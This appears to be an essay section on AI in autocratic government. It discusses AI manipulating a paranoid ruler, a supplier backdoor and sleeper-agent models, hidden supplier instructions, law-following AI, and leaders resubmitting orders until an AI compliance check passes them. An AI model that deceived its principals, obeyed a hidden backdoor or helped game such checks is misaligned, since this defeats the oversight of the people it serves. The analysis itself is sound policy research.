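In *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, an interview about his book *Nexus*, the historian Yuval Noah Harari says dictators should be terrified of AI. He points out that no democratic revolution ever toppled a Roman emperor, but powerful subordinates assassinated, overthrew or manipulated dozens of them. He argues that a dictator who brings in highly capable AI acquires a subordinate that is more powerful than any general and that he cannot control.

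Harari adds that concentrated power is easy to capture, because whoever controls the dictator controls the country. He expects that AI would very easily learn to manipulate a paranoid ruler. By the same reasoning, a committee should be harder to capture. An adviser who wanted to control China through a working Standing Committee would have to mislead at least four of its seven members, who could compare what they had heard.

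Svolik found that insiders carried out most unconstitutional removals of modern dictators, and the Roman record fits that pattern. But the generals and governors who threatened emperors had ambitions of their own. Harari's argument depends on an AI pursuing aims its owner did not give it, or on a person using the AI to deceive its owner. Such deception is already possible. That an AI might pursue aims it was not given is a serious worry among AI researchers, but nobody knows how likely this is in a system that runs a government.

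Neither Harari's argument nor Niu's shows that the party would recover its power. Zhao Gao's control over the emperor did not help the other officials, who were terrified of him. A leader controlled by software or a single aide may ignore the Central Committee as completely as one who makes his own decisions.

The danger of capture, however, gives a ruler a reason to keep some independent officials. A provincial secretary who can telephone the leader to say the figures are wrong is a check on the software. Niu recommends that AI systems keep a record of the documents they leave out, so that a reviewer can see whether reports of unrest, for example, are repeatedly omitted. The ruler would need to trust whoever reads those records.

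### Engineers and suppliers

The people who build and maintain the AI might be able to restrain a ruler. There would be few of them, so they could act together more easily, and they could stop work across many ministries at once. An engineer with the right access might matter more than a dozen ministers, as the head of the KGB did in 1964.

Davidson describes how a supplier could use this position. In his scenario, the head of an AI company fears that the government will take over the technology, so he has a *backdoor*, or hidden means of control, built into the company's next system. The system obeys the government in ordinary use but refuses orders that the company head strongly opposes, or even helps him seize power. Researchers have already built simple models of this kind, called *sleeper agents*. One wrote sound code when its instructions gave the year as 2023, but code with security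 flaws when the year was 2024. Davidson thinks these models prove that the idea can work, but that a usable version would have to be far more sophisticated.

A supplier can also influence an AI agent with hidden instructions. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) compares this with the legal duty of loyalty, which requires a human agent to act for the benefit of the person who hired them. The supplier's instructions can conflict with what the customer wants. A ministry that bought such a system might be giving orders to an agent that already had orders from its supplier.

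Engineers could sabotage a ruler, but they probably would not be a lasting check on one, because they would have trouble choosing a replacement. Provincial secretaries have seats on the Central Committee and a recognized say in who leads the party. Engineers have neither, and their colleagues across the state would have no particular reason to follow them.

AI suppliers may also be easy to replace. Shenzhen's districts have used models from DeepSeek, which publishes their *weights*, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. A government can therefore run a copy on its own computers even if the company objects. It can also buy from several companies and rotate the engineers, much as Mobutu rotated senior officials in Zaire. Suppliers would have more influence if the government needed their newest models or could run the AI only in their data centers.

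AI could eventually replace the engineers too. In Davidson's scenario, AI does all the company's research, and the company's head could dismiss the staff. An engineer in 2026 has some bargaining power because few people can do the job, but that advantage might not last long enough for engineers to gain a position like that of a regional secretary under Brezhnev.

The engineers therefore seem more dangerous to a ruler as plotters than as a standing group that makes him consult others or leave office when his term ends.

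### AI that follows the law

Some lawyers want AI in government to refuse illegal orders, whoever gives them. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, contrast such systems with "AI henchmen", which are loyal to their users and will break the law for them. Their example is a president who orders soldiers to assassinate a political rival. The soldiers have a legal duty to refuse and could go to prison if they obeyed. AI has no comparable fear of punishment, so its builders would have to train it to refuse.

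O'Keefe et al. (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, propose that the US Congress fund government AI agents only if the agents follow the law. An agency would have to show this in a set test before using them. The law would treat AI agents as "legal actors", which have duties but not necessarily rights. Critics object that AI is only a tool, and that people blame the person who stabs somebody rather than the knife. O'Keefe et al. reply that it would be reasonable to require a knife to retract its blade if it could detect a coming murder and do so.

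Davidson would go further and have AI systems report suspicious activity to several powerful people. In a ruling party, the systems might alert the whole Politburo if the leader ordered the police to follow one of its members. Officials would then have early, shared knowledge of what the ruler is doing, which is what they most lack.

Enforcing a term limit would be even simpler. If a general secretary's term ended at midnight on October 31, the software could stop accepting his orders at that moment. No official would have to be the first to object, so the collective action problem that protects many rulers would largely disappear.

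Law-following AI would restrain only a leader who broke a term limit, and most leaders who want to evade one try to change it. In 51 of the 60 attempts to evade presidential term limits that Versteeg and colleagues studied, the president tried to amend, replace or reinterpret the constitution. Whenever the president succeeded, the AI would have followed the new rule. It would also have accepted the 2018 amendment that abolished China's presidential term limit.

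A strict rule can also protect the wrong person. If the Kremlin's guards in 1953 had been AI systems that followed the party's rules, they would have had to defend Beria, the only one of Stalin's heirs who could have arrested the rest.

Somebody also has to decide what a rule means. LawAI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* lists established ways to settle disputes about meaning as one of law's advantages over morality. This is an advantage in a country with independent courts, but in China a party commission oversees the highest court, so the leader's allies could end up deciding what the AI had to obey. The problem also exists outside autocracies, and O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan include the American president's authority to interpret the law among their unanswered questions.

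### Developers' rules on seizing power

Some AI companies have set their own limits on helping people take power. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out how the American company Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, and Anthropic uses it to train them. The law review essay *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* quotes a passage that compares Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters. Claude should likewise refuse to help "concentrate power in illegitimate ways", even if Anthropic asks.

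OpenAI has been more cautious about refusal. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that if the company trained models to choose which instructions to obey by its own view of what is good for society, it would be judging morality on a very broad scale. OpenAI has separately committed, in its principles for national security work, to government uses of AI that avoid concentrating power and preserve human judgment.

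A model that judges legitimacy for itself might refuse to help a would-be dictator, but it might also refuse a lawful government because its developer had different politics. A model that leaves that judgment to its users is more predictable, but it offers less protection if the user is seizing power.

Either way, the company can rewrite its rules. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, notes that Anthropic's document does not address who is in charge of changes or who must approve them. Mowshowitz thinks it is much too early to make the document hard to amend. That is probably right for a new technology, but the document does not yet bind the company in Meng's sense, because the company can change it at will.

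These rules would also have little direct effect in Shenzhen, where the offices use Chinese models. And "illegitimate" is hard to apply to a ruling party. The word would clearly fit a general secretary's arrest of the whole Central Committee, but it would be harder to judge a general secretary who had investigators charge the members with corruption one at a time, often with good evidence.

All these proposals assume that AI reliably follows its rules, which developers still cannot guarantee in late 2026. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan ask how anyone can be sure that an agent will obey the law as carefully when nobody is watching, or that a secret phrase will not switch off its limits. A ruler has the same problem with an AI that is supposed to be loyal. But he may discover a failure sooner because he uses the system every day, whereas a rule against seizing power may not get a real test until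 someone tries to seize it.

### Searching for an order that passes

AI that enforces rules can help a later leader get around them. Peterson (2026), in *AI Governance under Political Turnover*, considers a government that uses AI to check whether official decisions comply with the law. To make the checks consistent, the government turns vague laws into fixed pass-or-fail tests. A new leader who inherits the system can keep revising and resubmitting an order until it passes.

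Suppose a party leader wants to get rid of a provincial secretary. The software blocks an order to dismiss her, which needs a committee's approval, and also blocks an order to suspend her for a year. But it allows the leader to send her on a six-month training course and name an acting replacement, and the leader can now do the same in eleven other provinces.

In an ordinary bureaucracy, the leader would have had to discuss these ideas with several officials, any of whom might have refused or warned the secretary. The software gives the leader an answer without involving those officials.

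A simplified version of Peterson's model shows how quickly the danger grows. Let *v* be the chance that one version of an order passes, shifts power to the leader and stays in force long enough to matter. If the leader can try *M* versions in each of *N* offices, the chance that at least one works is:

1 − (1 − *v*)^(*M* × *N*)

The table uses invented numbers and sets *v* at 1 percent.

| Offices using the system | Versions tried in each | Chance that at least one works |
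|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10% |
| 20 | 10 | 87% |
| 20 | 2 | 33% |

The formula treats every attempt as independent. A real leader would learn from each failure, and a trick that worked in one office might work in others with similar software, so the danger could grow faster than the table shows.

Peterson argues that fixed tests and good records at first make open abuse easier to detect, and does not conclude that governments should avoid clear rules. Once most of that abuse has stopped, further standardization adds less protection and makes loopholes easier to find and reuse. In Peterson's view, records that help outsiders check a decision therefore reduce the risk, while uniform tests that insiders can learn increase it. Governments can limit how many versions of an order a leader may submit, keep the people who test it separate from those who carry it out, and make bad decisions quicker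 to reverse.

The model is about democracies in which an autocrat wins office, and Peterson does not test it on real cases. It fits some ruling parties better than others. Xi has less need to search for loopholes because he can usually get the rule changed. To Lam's position is intermediate because only a party congress can amend Vietnam's party statutes, though the leadership can issue regulations under them. If the party used AI to check new regulations against the statutes, a general secretary with access to it could try out dozens of drafts before showing one to the Politburo.
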